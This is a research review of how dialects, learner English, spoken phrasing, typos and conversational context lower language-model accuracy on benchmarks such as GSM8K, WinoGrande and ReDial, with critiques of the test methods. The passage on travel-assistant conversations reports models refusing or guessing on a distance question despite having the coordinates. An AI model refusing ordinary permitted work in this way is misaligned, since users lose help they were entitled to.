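Lee and colleagues report in their abstract that accuracy fell by up to 46.3% on non-standard English. That figure matches Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop on WinoGrande, from 91.1% in standard English to an average of 44.8% in simulated beginners' English across ten native languages. The researchers produced this English, which is not a dialect, by replacing difficult words, removing grammar that beginners don't yet use, and adding errors typical of each native language. Gemini's 44.8% is below chance, which is a sign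 of faulty questions or scoring.

The results on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, also suggest that some problems lost necessary information when they were put into beginner English. The seven models scored between 91.1% and 96.4% in standard English and between 71.6% and 76.5% in beginner English. If about a fifth of the problems had lost a number or a relation needed to solve them, strong models of different kinds would score about the same, as these did.

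*Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) repeats this pattern with newer models. With wording influenced by Arabic, GSM8K accuracy fell as follows:

| | Standard English | Arabic-influenced learner English | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.8% | 71.7% | 25.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.5% | 69.6% | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.2% | 60.2% | 27.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 54.5% | 22.4 |

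GPT-5.2 is a far stronger model than Llama-3-8B, but its score fell slightly more on the learner-English problems. It did much better with typing errors, scoring 91.0% at the heaviest rate tested. Testing people on the same learner-English problems would show how many of the problems can still be solved.

The drops for the 18 English dialects in Trans-EnV were far smaller. On GSM8K, the models lost 1.4 to 2.5 points. About a third of the problems were identical in both versions, so the loss on the altered ones was roughly three points. The average loss was 1.7 points on MMLU and 0.9 on ARC, a set of school science questions.

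Lee and colleagues conclude that dialect lowers scores more on tasks requiring reasoning than on tasks requiring knowledge, with average drops of 4.7 and 1.3 points. Nearly all of that difference comes from WinoGrande, where the models lost about 11 points. They lost only about 2 points on GSM8K, which requires more steps of reasoning. WinoGrande questions also had twice as many dialect features as GSM8K questions, and their answers often depend on one or two words. The larger average drop on reasoning tasks therefore seems to reflect how sensitive WinoGrande questions are to changes in wording, rather than how much reasoning they need.

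### EnDive's reversals

In EnDive, which covers five dialects, Gupta and colleagues also found large drops on WSC, a pronoun test that is an older relative of WinoGrande. With chain of thought, GPT-4o scored about 88% on the standard version and between 55% and 70% in the dialects. Its score fell by 5 to 11 points on FOLIO's logic problems. On COPA, the commonsense test, it stayed within about a point of the standard result in every dialect.

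Other scores were higher in dialect. On MBPP, GPT-4o with chain of thought solved about 74% of the coding problems in standard English and 79% to 84% in dialect. Some of the sets are also tiny. The filter that removed lightly changed questions left only 26 of HumanEval's 164 problems in the AAVE version, so one answer changes the score by almost four points.

GPT-4o-mini's results on GSM8K show how misleading the gaps can be:

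| GPT-4o-mini on GSM8K | Standard English | Five dialects |
|---|---|---|
| Without a request to reason | about 89% | 33–36% |
| With chain of thought | about 90% | 89–92% |

A gap of more than 50 points between the standard and dialect problems disappears when the prompt asks for reasoning. If the model couldn't understand the dialects, asking it to reason would be unlikely to close the gap completely. The model probably wrote out its working on the standard problems whether or not the prompt asked for it, but on the dialect problems only when asked.

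The standard scores are also doubtful. In the preprint, the standard scores listed beside the AAVE results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-v3 without chain of thought are within 0.1 points of each other on 9 of the 12 tasks, while their AAVE scores differ by as much as 17 points. Two models from different companies would rarely agree so closely in independent runs. Gupta and colleagues expanded the published version to seven models and again concluded that models consistently do worse in dialect, but the preprint's figures are too irregular to show how much worse.

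### Questions about a text in Vietnamese

VialectBench, published in August 2026, tests whether models can find an answer in a passage, choose the right answer to a question about a text, judge whether one statement follows from another, and identify the emotion in a social media post. People can disagree about emotion labels, but the other three tasks have fairly clear answers. The table shows the ten models' average loss in points, and GPT-4o's loss across all six dialect groups. Negative numbers are gains.

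| | Northern | Southern | Nghe An and Ha Tinh | Around Hue | All six groups | GPT-4o, all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the answer | 0.2 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 9.8 | 5.2 | −0.5 |
| Multiple choice | 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Does it follow? | −1.5 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Emotion | −0.7 | 0.7 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| All tasks | −0.4 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 1.0 |

Scores fell most on finding the answer in a passage. Tran and colleagues suggest that dialect makes it harder to match the question to the relevant part of the passage, which stays in standard Vietnamese. The scoring may add to the drop because it measures how many words the model's answer shares with the expected one. If a dialect question leads a model to answer in dialect, the model loses points even when it has found the right information.

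The size of the drop on this task also varied widely between models. On the dialects around Hue, Qwen2.5-0.5B fell from 38.9 to 17.1 and Mistral 7B from 54.3 to 34.4, while GPT-4o fell only from 83.2 to 81.6. On the Nghe An and Ha Tinh group, GPT-4o gained three points, though models lost more than eight on average.

GPT-4o's score fell most, by 2.8 points, when it had to judge whether one statement follows from another, the task most like ReDial's logic questions. But this task has only 100 source questions, so the drop is weak evidence of a special difficulty with logic.

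### Do stronger models have smaller gaps?

In ReDial, weaker models lose more if the loss is measured as a share of the standard score. This measure suits most of ReDial because guessing almost never solves a mathematics, planning or code problem. o1 lost 3% of its correct answers in AAVE and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 6%. Mistral 7B and Mixtral, two of the weakest models, lost 28% and 29%. GPT-4o lost 14%, but only 5% when the prompt asked for chain of thought.

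In Vietnamese, the strongest model was also the most stable. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the versions with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters both lost about 4.5 points on average, while the largest, with 7 billion, lost 2.7.

On the Arabic exam questions, model size had little effect on the gap between standard Arabic and the dialects. Jais-2-70B, the strongest model tested, averaged 70.7% in standard Arabic and 67.2% in the dialects, a gap of 3.5 points. Its 8-billion-parameter version scored about 12 points lower in both but had almost the same gap, 3.7 points. After correction for guessing, the larger model kept 92% of its standard Arabic performance in the dialects and the smaller one kept 89%. The larger model's gap was 1.9 points in Emirati and 5.7 in Moroccan, so the dialect mattered more than model size.

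Stronger models were no more robust than weaker ones on Zhou and colleagues' AAVE version of MMLU or on Trans-EnV's dialects. On GSM8K, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 2.1 points and Llama-3.3-70B lost 2.0. Lee and colleagues suggest that models built for reasoning are more robust, but their results are mixed. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions such as a word limit, the reasoning model o4-mini lost about 20 points across eight dialects, while Llama-3.3-70B lost about 8. Where strong and weak models lose about the same amount, damaged questions are a likely cause.

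Stronger models have smaller gaps mainly where native speakers wrote the variants, as in ReDial and VialectBench. That makes the improvement more believable, but the evidence there comes from a few models.

### Models of 2026

The most direct evidence on newer models comes from *The Dialect Tax* (2026), which repeated the ReDial experiment with modified questions. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 mini and open models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, with and without chain of thought. The gap between standard English and AAVE appeared in every family and at every size.

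The gap therefore persists in models newer than those of 2024, but each condition had only about 300 questions. If repeating a run flips 7.5% of the answers, as Hu and colleagues found for five open models, a gap of less than about three points could easily be chance. o1's gap in 2024 was smaller than that. A test of this size can confirm that a gap of five or ten points persists, but it is too small to show whether the best models have eliminated a gap of two or three.

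*Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026) separates the effect of language from the effect of local details, which other tests often combine. It gives mathematics problems in standard Arabic and five dialects, once as a plain translation and once with local names, places, currencies and ways of writing numbers. The local details generally lowered the accuracy of the 11 models tested. They also changed which problems a model solved, even when its total score stayed about the same.

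This matters for other dialect tests because rewriters sometimes add local details there too. In one of EnDive's Indian English problems, for example, a drink that cost $0.25 an ounce costs 25 paise. The arithmetic is the same, but a wrong answer could come from the change of currency rather than the dialect.

Dialect can also affect tasks that a model does for a user. *Lost in the Request* (2026) tested agents that search a person's email and act on requests. Dialect wording lowered their performance on all three benchmarks. They did worse even when they had found the right email, so poor searching was not the only cause. The requests contained dialect features at the highest density that linguists have recorded, which the paper calls a deliberate worst case. Most people's requests would probably cause smaller drops.

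## What happens when questions are worded the way people speak?

A question dictated in standard English still looks different from a benchmark question, because people hesitate, change their minds halfway and join facts with "and" when they speak. This spoken style can occur in any dialect and doesn't require dialect words or grammar.

*VocalBench-DF* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates interruptions in speech with a question about the capital of France. A filler is a sound or phrase with no content, as in "What is the capital of, um, France?" In a correction, the speaker first asks about Italy, then says "No, wait, I mean" and switches to France. In a restart, the speaker begins with something irrelevant, says "Let's start over", and then asks the question. Speakers also tend to string several facts together in one long sentence.

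Typing errors are different again because they damage the spelling of a word but otherwise leave the sentence unchanged. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) lists four types: a wrong letter, an extra letter, a missing letter, and two letters in the wrong order.

Hu and colleagues compared spoken style with typing errors in August 2026, using HIVE, their set of tools for imitating both.

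### Turning written questions into spoken ones

Hu and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4. The six benchmarks were GSM8K, two newer sets modelled on it, HumanEval's programming problems, TruthfulQA (questions that invite a common misconception), and the science and mathematics part of MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options). Each test used 200 questions, except HumanEval, which used all 164. The researchers repeated each test with five random seeds, which changed both the sample of questions and the spoken rewording, and compared the scores on every variant with those on the original versions of the same questions.

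Qwen2.5-7B wrote the spoken versions. Its instructions were to write what a person would say aloud, as speech recognition software would transcribe it, and to keep every number, name and unit. The casual version imitates a podcast conversation, with hesitations in about 5% of words. The prepared version imitates someone giving a talk, with about 1.5%. One problem begins like this:

| Version | Opening words |
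|---|---|
| Written | "Miguel uses 2 pads of paper a week." |
| Prepared | "So, Miguel uses two pads of paper each week." |
| Casual | "um, so, like, if Miguel, uh, uses two pads of paper, you know" |

Qwen overdid the casual style. Its questions averaged 69 words, up from 41, and contained about eight fillers each. Fillers made up roughly 12% of the words, more than twice the requested rate.

Across all the benchmarks, casual wording lowered accuracy by 4.5 points and prepared wording by 2.2. On GSM8K, the losses were 5.7 and 2.6 points. With casual wording, 21 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark showed a statistically significant loss, and one showed a gain. The largest loss was 20.3 points, for Qwen3-8B on HumanEval.

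Writing numbers as words, dropping articles and prepositions, and removing capitals or punctuation had almost no effect on the models' performance. Hu and colleagues also describe prepared speech as "essentially free", but that understates a loss of more than two points.

Qwen2.5-7B also produced the estimates that 11% of the casual versions and 6% of the prepared ones had lost their meaning. A 7-billion-parameter model is a weak check on its own output, so the true shares could be higher or lower.

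### Fillers and run-on sentences

Fillers are an obvious possible cause of the lower accuracy on casual questions, so Hu and colleagues tested them in two ways. When they added fillers to the written questions and changed nothing else, accuracy fell by 2.6 points. Deleting the fillers from the casual versions did not restore accuracy for any model.

The first result shows that fillers alone can hurt performance, and the second shows that casual text hurts it even without fillers. The two effects don't simply add up, because if fillers accounted for a separate 2.6 points of the loss from casual text, deleting them should have recovered those points. Deleting fillers may not help if the other casual features are enough to cause the same errors.

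Neither control is perfect. The program put about nine fillers into a 41-word question, a higher density than in the casual versions, and often put them where nobody would hesitate ("how many sheets does I mean, he use"). Deleting fillers left stray commas behind, as in "so, if Miguel, uses two pads of paper". The added fillers may therefore do more harm than natural ones, and the leftover commas may hide some of the benefit of deletion. The safest conclusion is that removing "um" and "you know" from a transcript won't make up for the way the rest is phrased.

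To look for other causes, Hu and colleagues read 20 GSM8K problems that Llama-3.1-8B had solved in the written version but got wrong in the casual one. All 20 had passed the check for meaning. None of the errors was in arithmetic, and in 11 cases the model had attached a fact to the wrong thing or dropped it. In one of these problems, each DVD can be played 1,000 times before it breaks, and two DVDs have been played 356 and 135 times. Given the written version, Llama correctly calculated (1,000 − 356) + (1,000 − 135) = 1,509 remaining plays. The casual version put the limit in the middle of a long chain of clauses, and Llama applied it to both DVDs together, calculating 1,000 − (356 + 135) = 509.

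In another five cases, Llama worked out the right intermediate amounts but answered the wrong final question. Three of the 20 rewrites had changed the meaning of the problem despite passing the check. Some of the other failures may be due to chance, since HIVE's re-runs suggest that seven or eight answers in 200 would change from right to wrong even with identical wording, but chance would not explain why so many of the errors involved attaching a fact to the wrong thing.

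### How many of the original tokens survive?

Hu and colleagues looked for one measure that would predict the damage from all their changes, spoken and typed. The best they found was the share of the original question's tokens that remain after the change. Adding "um" leaves the original tokens in place, while misspelling "paper" as "pazer" replaces its token with other fragments.

Across 18 kinds of change, this share had a correlation of 0.79 with the effect on accuracy, so it accounts for about 62% of the variation between them. The number of tokens added was a much weaker predictor, with a correlation of −0.28. Some examples:

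| Change to the question | Original tokens kept | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Some words swapped for others that sound alike | 99.0% | 0.3 |
| Final question moved to the front | 95.7% | 1.8 |
| Fillers added | 94.7% | 2.6 |
| Some articles and prepositions dropped | 94.2% | 0.2 |
| Spoken version compressed into textbook style | 52.1% | 15.3 |

The measure is a poor guide to the effect of milder changes. Adding fillers lowers the score by 2.6 points, while dropping small words barely changes it, even though both leave almost the same share of tokens in place.

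The effect of losing tokens is also hard to separate from the effect of losing meaning. The compressed versions keep the fewest tokens, but Qwen classified 27% of them as changing the meaning of the original question, and even a perfect reasoner would lose points on those.

Typing errors should give a cleaner test, because HIVE never changes the numbers and a reader can usually guess the intended word. With 15.7% of characters changed in each case, replacing letters lowered scores by 23.8 points, while swapping or doubling them lowered scores by 2.4. But replacing a letter removes it, while swapping or doubling keeps it in the word, so the difference may reflect how much information about the word survives rather than how the model splits it into tokens.

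### Spoken wording and multiple choice

Spoken wording lowered scores more than typing errors did on tasks where the model had to construct an answer, such as solving an arithmetic problem or writing a program. On multiple-choice questions, both lowered scores by about the same amount. Spoken wording lowered scores on TruthfulQA, though by less than on programming.

Most commonsense tests, including COPA, HellaSwag and PIQA, are multiple choice. Researchers usually keep this format when they convert the questions into audio. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) used spoken versions of StoryCloze, HellaSwag, PIQA and three other benchmarks, all of them multiple choice. A small drop in score on such a test may therefore underestimate how much worse a model does when somebody asks an everyday question aloud and expects an explanation or a plan.

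Answer options can help models a great deal. *Green Shielding* (2026) removed them from two sets of medical exam questions, and accuracy fell by 22.2% on MedQA and 3.9% on MedXpertQA. HIVE rewords only the question, so a model that relies on the options, as many do on HellaSwag, can look robust to the rewording.

HIVE included no commonsense benchmark, so this is an inference from other subjects. Its multiple-choice sets also differ from GSM8K and HumanEval in both content and format. Giving the models the same arithmetic problems with and without answer options would show whether content or format matters. For common sense, researchers could remove the answer options from COPA, ask in casual language what probably broke the man's toe, and have people judge the replies.

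### Memorisation, retraining and thinking

Models' familiarity with benchmark questions explains little of the loss. Besides GSM1k, Hu and colleagues used GSM-Symbolic, which puts new names and numbers into GSM8K problems, and found a loss of 8.8 points, compared with 9.0 on GSM8K. GSM-Symbolic is a weaker check than GSM1k because it keeps problem structures that a model may have seen.

The loss on GSM1k was about a fifth smaller than on GSM8K, but the difference may not be due to memorisation. Three of the models scored 7.1 to 8.5 points lower on the written GSM1k problems than on the GSM8K ones, so they had fewer correct answers to lose. For example, a model that fell from 80% to 71% on one test and from 72% to 65% on the other would lose about a tenth of its correct answers on both.

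Hu and colleagues then tried to close the gap between written and casual accuracy through training. They collected a model's correct answers to the written questions and trained it to give the same answers to the reworded ones, adjusting only a small set of added weights. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap closed only when the model got worse at written questions. The strongest training raised casual accuracy from 57.2% to 58.3% but lowered written accuracy from 60.9% to 58.0%. The gentlest lowered written accuracy only to 60.3%, but casual accuracy also fell slightly, to 56.5%.

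More thorough training might still help. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, used a related method on a different problem, in which users reveal the details of a task over several messages. They trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to respond as they would if they had received all the details at once, and the models reached 92–100% of their single-message performance. Models of this size can evidently learn to handle less convenient input, although colloquial wording may need a different solution from details spread over several messages.

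Letting the model think first helped with typing errors. Qwen3-8B can answer with or without a stretch of written reasoning, so Hu and colleagues ran it both ways on 164 GSM8K problems. These are the points it lost:

| Change to the question | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Letters replaced at random | 7.3 | about 0 |
| Neighbouring keys hit | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Fillers added | 2.3 | 1.2 |
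| Casual speech | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Prepared speech | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Compressed speech | 27.0 | 33.5 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that thinking reduces the accuracy lost to typing errors but does almost nothing about the loss from spoken wording. Users who dictate still benefit from thinking, however. It raised accuracy on the written problems from 78.7% to 88.4%, and the table implies that it raised accuracy on the casual ones from 72.3% to 82.9%. Accuracy was therefore higher on casual problems with thinking than on written problems without it.

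Faulty rewrites may also explain why the spoken losses persist. If 11% of the casual problems no longer match the original question, and Qwen3-8B misses all of those, it loses up to 9.7 points however well it reasons. The corresponding figure for prepared speech is 5.3 points, and both figures exceed the losses that remained with thinking. A model that reasons better answers more of the original problems correctly, so faulty rewrites can lower its score more, which may be part of why the compressed versions got worse. A fair comparison would use only problems that people had checked.

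The encouraging result on typing errors may not generalize either. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 with and without thinking. The two versions were almost equally accurate on clean text, but with keyboard errors the thinking version lost 14.7 points, more than any other frontier system in the comparison. Neither result is conclusive, because the GPT-5.4 test used a sample of 100 and HIVE tested a single small model.

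### Small models and imitation speech

Hu and colleagues warn that the losses they measured are not estimates for the strongest assistants, which are far more capable than a 14-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues tested a stronger model, GPT-4o, on synthetic recordings of 2,300 factual questions, which they transcribed with OpenAI's Whisper. It scored 60.7% on fluent speech. It kept 96% of that accuracy when they added fillers, 99% when they added corrections or restarts, and 83% when they added repeated words and sounds.

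GPT-4o therefore handles short questions well despite interruptions. But "What is the capital of France?" doesn't involve a series of facts that the model could confuse, and Whisper may have left some of the fillers out of its transcripts. The DVD problem is harder than any question in that set.

HIVE's spoken text also didn't come from recorded speech, so it has none of the mistakes that speech recognition makes with real voices. Audio can lower accuracy even when the words stay the same. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) transcribed spoken questions from BIG-bench Hard before a language model answered them, and accuracy was 5.3 points lower than with the written originals. The loss varies greatly by task. In *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (2026), most gaps between speech and text were below 8 points, and a single puzzle about who is lying accounted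 for most of the total gap.

*Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025) found a much larger gap: voice models were on average 40.4 points less accurate than text models. But it compared pairs such as GPT-realtime and GPT-5, which are different models, so the gap can't be attributed to speech alone.

### The same question inside a conversation

People also ask questions in the middle of a conversation, and that alone can lower a model's accuracy. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2026) introduces BOULDER, a set of eight travel tasks with 100 questions each. The tasks include calculating the price of a hotel booking, finding the last train that arrives before sunset, and judging how far a restaurant is from a hotel. Some need common sense as well as arithmetic. For example, a double room costs the same even if one of the two guests arrives a day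 late.

Each question appears once with only the data needed to answer it, and once at the end of a conversation with a travel assistant that has already looked up the same data. Kartáč and colleagues kept the wording of the question as close as possible in the two versions, then changed parts of the setting separately. The scores below are averages of the published results for the eight tasks, where 1 is perfect. Some tasks give partial credit for a near miss.

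| Setting | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 235B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question on its own | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| On its own, with instructions to be a friendly travel assistant | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| On its own, but after several turns of conversation | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Travel assistant, everything in one message, no search tools | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Full conversation | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.37 |

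All eight models did worse in the full conversation. The role of travel assistant lowered three models' scores a little, and several turns of conversation lowered them more. Almost half of Claude's drop after several turns came from one task, about restaurant opening hours. Claude did well on that task in the full conversation, so the effects of the individual steps are less reliable than the overall pattern.

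Much of the drop in scores seems to come from models answering too soon. When asked the questions on their own, the models usually wrote out their working. In conversation, they gave shorter replies and often stated an answer before calculating it. Cohere's Command A quoted £780 for a hotel booking, then listed rooms costing £240 and £600, which total £840. When asked how far a restaurant was from a hotel, models sometimes refused to answer or guessed a round number of miles, although they had the coordinates. Qwen3 4B's score on that task fell from 1.00 to 0.03.

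Telling the models to take more time when a question needs reasoning raised Qwen3 4B's average score in conversation from 0.37 to 0.54 and Claude's from 0.78 to 0.83. Kartáč and colleagues did not test models that reason privately before replying, which they consider too slow and expensive for this kind of service. The scores of such models might drop less in conversation.

Models also perform much worse when users supply a task piece by piece. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) cites a drop of about 30% compared with giving the full task in one message. That comparison, too, changes both the setting and how much information the model has at each point, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of colloquial wording.

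HIVE changes the wording of single, isolated questions, while BOULDER changes the setting and keeps the question almost the same. Someone who dictates to a travel assistant faces both problems at once. Adding the two losses together would overstate the combined effect, because a model that already guesses a price without calculating it can't do much worse when the question is a run-on sentence.

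## Which features of the wording cause the errors?

Rewriting a question in dialect changes spelling, grammar and phrasing at once. To find out which changes cause the errors, researchers have introduced some of them separately, translated questions back into the standard language, and trained models on dialect text.

### Unfamiliar text

The simplest explanation is that models have seen little dialect text and do badly on anything unfamiliar. AAVE is less familiar to them than standard English. On ReDial, Llama-3.1-70B had nearly twice the perplexity on the AAVE questions as on the standard ones. Perplexity more than doubled for two smaller Microsoft models, Phi-3-Medium (12.5 against 5.9) and Phi-3-Mini (15.9 against 7.1).

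Lin and colleagues tested this explanation by making the standard questions just as unexpected. They replaced, deleted and added characters and words, a few at a time, until the perplexity passed that of the AAVE version. If unfamiliarity were the only problem, a model should do equally badly on both texts at the same perplexity. Llama-3.1-70B and Phi-3-Medium did worse on AAVE, even though random changes can destroy information that a careful rewrite into AAVE keeps.

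However, perplexity is an average, so two texts can have the same perplexity for different reasons. A typing error may make one token very unexpected and leave the rest of the sentence normal, while a dialect may make many tokens slightly unexpected. So although general unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain those two models' errors, particular words or constructions may still contribute to them.

*The Dialect Tax* reports a similar comparison for models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. AAVE lowered their accuracy by 3.09 points, while character errors and translation into other languages lowered it by only 0.04 to 1.23 points. The small effect of character errors is suspicious, because one condition deleted about 15% of the characters, and replacing a similar share in HIVE lowered accuracy by 23.8 points. Many of the models may have been too weak to solve the problems in any version.

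The same paper tested whether the errors come from the way dialect spellings break into tokens. It gave nine models both versions split into single characters. The accuracy gap widened for five models and narrowed for four, with no significant overall change. Tokenization therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause, although the models were trained on their usual tokens.

In Vietnamese, perplexity and accuracy match closely when the results are grouped by dialect. Tran and colleagues calculated how many times higher the perplexity of each VialectBench rewrite was than that of its original:

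| Dialect group | Perplexity ratio | Average accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Northern | 0.93 | −0.4 |
| Southern | 1.49 | 1.8 |
| Da Nang to Binh Thuan | 1.90 | 2.4 |
| Thanh Hoa | 1.91 | 2.2 |
| Nghe An and Ha Tinh | 2.73 | 4.7 |
| Around Hue | 3.33 | 6.2 |

The groups are in the same order in both columns, except for the two that are almost tied on perplexity. The correlation is 0.99, though it is based on only six groups.

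When the same results are grouped by task, a higher perplexity ratio no longer goes with a larger drop. Multiple-choice questions had the lowest ratio (1.44) but the second-largest drop (2.6 points). Judging whether one statement follows from another had a ratio of 2.24 and the smallest drop (1.5 points), partly because several models were already scoring close to chance.

Even the close match between dialects doesn't show that unfamiliarity causes the errors. A rewrite that changes more words usually has higher perplexity, but it also gives the model more chances to misread a crucial word and the rewriter more chances to alter the meaning. Tran and colleagues also calculated perplexity with a single small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and warn that another model might order the dialects differently.

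Perplexity is also a poor guide to the size of the loss in other tests. When Pan and colleagues converted BoolQ's yes-or-no questions into Singaporean English, average perplexity rose nearly thirteenfold, from 399 to 5,110. The three models they tested lost 3.1 to 5.6 points, less than the average loss around Hue, where perplexity tripled. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models to calculate perplexity. The share of surviving tokens in HIVE had a similar weakness, since it predicted large losses better than small ones.

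### One grammar rule at a time

Pan and colleagues used Multi-VALUE to change one grammatical feature at a time. They applied each rule to every question with a matching sentence, left the answer options alone, and compared accuracy before and after. They concentrated on rules that Multi-VALUE treats as obligatory in at least one of their dialects. These are some of the results, with made-up examples for prepositions and articles:

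| Rule | Example | Questions affected | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It" for "there" (existential "it") | "is it a difference" | 1,629 | 3.1 |
| "Y'all" for "you" | "can y'all drive" | 1,377 | 1.3 |
| Missing prepositions | "she goes school" | 28,036 | 1.2 |
| Missing "is" or "are" before a noun phrase (dropped copula) | "Alpha emission a type of what?" | 5,911 | 1.0 |
| Missing "a" or "an" | "he has dog" | 9,671 | 0.3 |

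The three rules that Pan and colleagues singled out might mislead a model in different ways. "It" normally refers to something already mentioned. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered "no" when asked whether there is a difference between a maid of honour and a chief bridesmaid, but answered "yes" when the question began "is it a difference". The model may have searched for something that "it" could refer to, or interpreted the question as being about what kind of thing the difference is.

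A dropped copula leaves the question without a main verb. In "Which fraction greater than 2 over 5?", the words after "fraction" could be a description, with the actual question still to come. GPT-4o-mini correctly chose 5 over 10 for the standard version, but for this one it chose 4 over 10, which equals 2 over 5. Its switch from "radioactivity" to "radiation" on the question about alpha emission is less clearly a mistake, because many readers would accept the new answer.

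Errors caused by "y'all" are harder to explain, because the word hardly changes the meaning. One question asks for the critical value for a 94% confidence interval, which is 1.88. When "You need to" became "Y'all gotta", GPT-4o-mini answered 1.96, the more familiar value for a 95% interval. The casual opening may have prompted a less careful answer, or the model may already have been close to answering 1.96 with the original wording.

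Pan and colleagues then compared each of the three rules with a full conversion into dialect, using only questions that the rule applied to and the model had answered correctly in standard English. Each rule alone produced at least 45% of the loss from the full conversion, and 64–85% for the American dialects.

These shares are probably too high, because selecting questions that the model initially got right inflates the effect of a single rule. In another experiment, Pan and colleagues measured this inflation by comparing the accuracy lost, in points, with and without that selection, on questions to which three Singaporean rules applied. One of the rules puts "one" after a clause instead of "who" or "that" before it.

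| Rule applied | All questions | Only those first answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Missing prepositions | 0.49 | 2.79 |
| Dropped copula | 0.34 | 2.95 |
| "One" for "who" or "that" | 0.38 | 2.51 |
| All three | 2.00 | 5.77 |

Each rule alone produces 17–25% of the combined loss on all questions, but 44–51% on the selected questions. One small change may overturn many of the lucky or borderline answers, which leaves fewer for the other changes to overturn.

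When the rules are combined, the loss on the selected questions is smaller than the sum of the separate losses (a sum of 8.25 points), but the loss on all questions is larger than the sum (1.21 points). The result for all questions is the better guide to the net effect, and it suggests that models handle one odd construction more easily than several at once.

The 45% figure also applies only to questions that a rule can change. Existential "it" affects about 5% of the questions in Pan and colleagues' three benchmarks. Multiplying the loss by the number of questions gives about 50 lost answers for existential "it" and about 340 for missing prepositions, which do less damage per question but occur far more often. The abstract's claim that three rules explain most of the loss in several dialects is therefore too broad. For a developer deciding what to fix first, how often a feature occurs matters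 as much as the damage it does each time.

### Phrases and instructions

Grammar rules leave out much of what a speaker would change when rewording a question in AAVE. Lin and colleagues applied AAVE grammar rules to ReDial's standard questions at increasing densities and tested five models. Accuracy generally fell as the density rose, but even at the maximum it usually fell much less than on human-written AAVE. Only Phi-3-Mini lost more accuracy on the rule-generated text.

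One explanation is that people rewriting a text in AAVE change phrases that no grammar rule covers. To find these changes, Lin and colleagues calculated mutual information, which measures how much a token's presence helps predict whether a text is the standard or the AAVE version. The tokens with the highest mutual information were the apostrophe, "up", "in", "gon" and "gotta". The AAVE writers often used "up" in phrases such as "wrap that answer up", where the standard version has "encode the final answer".

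Lin and colleagues then checked whether GPT-4o did worse on questions with more of these tokens. The rank correlation between the number of these tokens and the change in performance was −0.318, compared with −0.256 for a list of 12 well-documented AAVE features such as "finna" and "ain't". They conclude that phrasing beyond the well-documented features also matters.

The evidence for that conclusion is modest, because both correlations are weak and both lists include the apostrophe, "gon" and "gotta". The type of task could also explain much of the correlation. Most of GPT-4o's lost answers were on planning questions, and the AAVE version of the fishing trip repeats "You gotta deal with" in each of its six ordering rules. If other planning questions do the same, "gotta" may correlate with lost answers only because it is common in planning questions. Calculating the correlations separately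 for each type of task would remove this problem.

The human-written AAVE may also cause more errors because it changes more of the text. A fair comparison would change the same number of words in both versions.

The clearest case of misread phrasing is in the programming questions, where the standard version tells the model to write a function and name it `python_function`. One AAVE version reads "you gon' write a python function, python_function". GPT-4o treated this as a general statement about writing a function and missed the instruction about its name. Automatic tests normally call the function by name, so an otherwise correct program fails every test if its function has the wrong name.

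The results for the two sources of programming questions fit this explanation. HumanEval questions include the function's header, which contains its name, whereas MBPP questions describe the task and give some example tests. A model that misses the naming instruction should therefore fail more often on MBPP. AAVE wording lowered the 13 models' average accuracy by 3.5 points on HumanEval and 10.6 on MBPP. GPT-4o doesn't follow this pattern. It lost 6.1 points on HumanEval and gained 0.7 on MBPP, so missed names can't explain its overall loss on code.

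In mathematics, GPT-4o made some of its errors after it had started reasoning. One question asks how many more movies than books there are in a series of 8 books and 10 movies. It also includes the irrelevant detail that "you read 19 books and watched 61 movies". GPT-4o ignored such details in standard English but used them in AAVE. The dialect may have made it harder to tell which facts were relevant to the question.

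Another of Lin and colleagues' examples looks more like a faulty rewrite. A baker sells 4 fewer boxes of apple pie on Saturday than on Sunday. The AAVE version adds that his gingerbread sales rose by 5 boxes on Sunday and that he also sold "15 more boxes of apple pie". GPT-4o interpreted this as 15 more boxes of pie than on Saturday, then identified a contradiction with the difference of 4. That is the natural reading of the sentence, though Lin and colleagues count it as the model's mistake. The problem makes sense only if 15 is Sunday's total, so the "more" after 15 probably shouldn't be there.

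### Does translating the question back help?

Misunderstanding the dialect is probably not the only cause of the errors. If it were, rewriting the question in the standard language should restore the model's accuracy. Lin and colleagues asked models to rephrase each question in standard English before answering it. This generally raised accuracy on both the AAVE and the standard versions, but the AAVE scores still didn't reach the scores the models had achieved on the standard questions without rephrasing. Rephrasing also made the answers longer and therefore more expensive.

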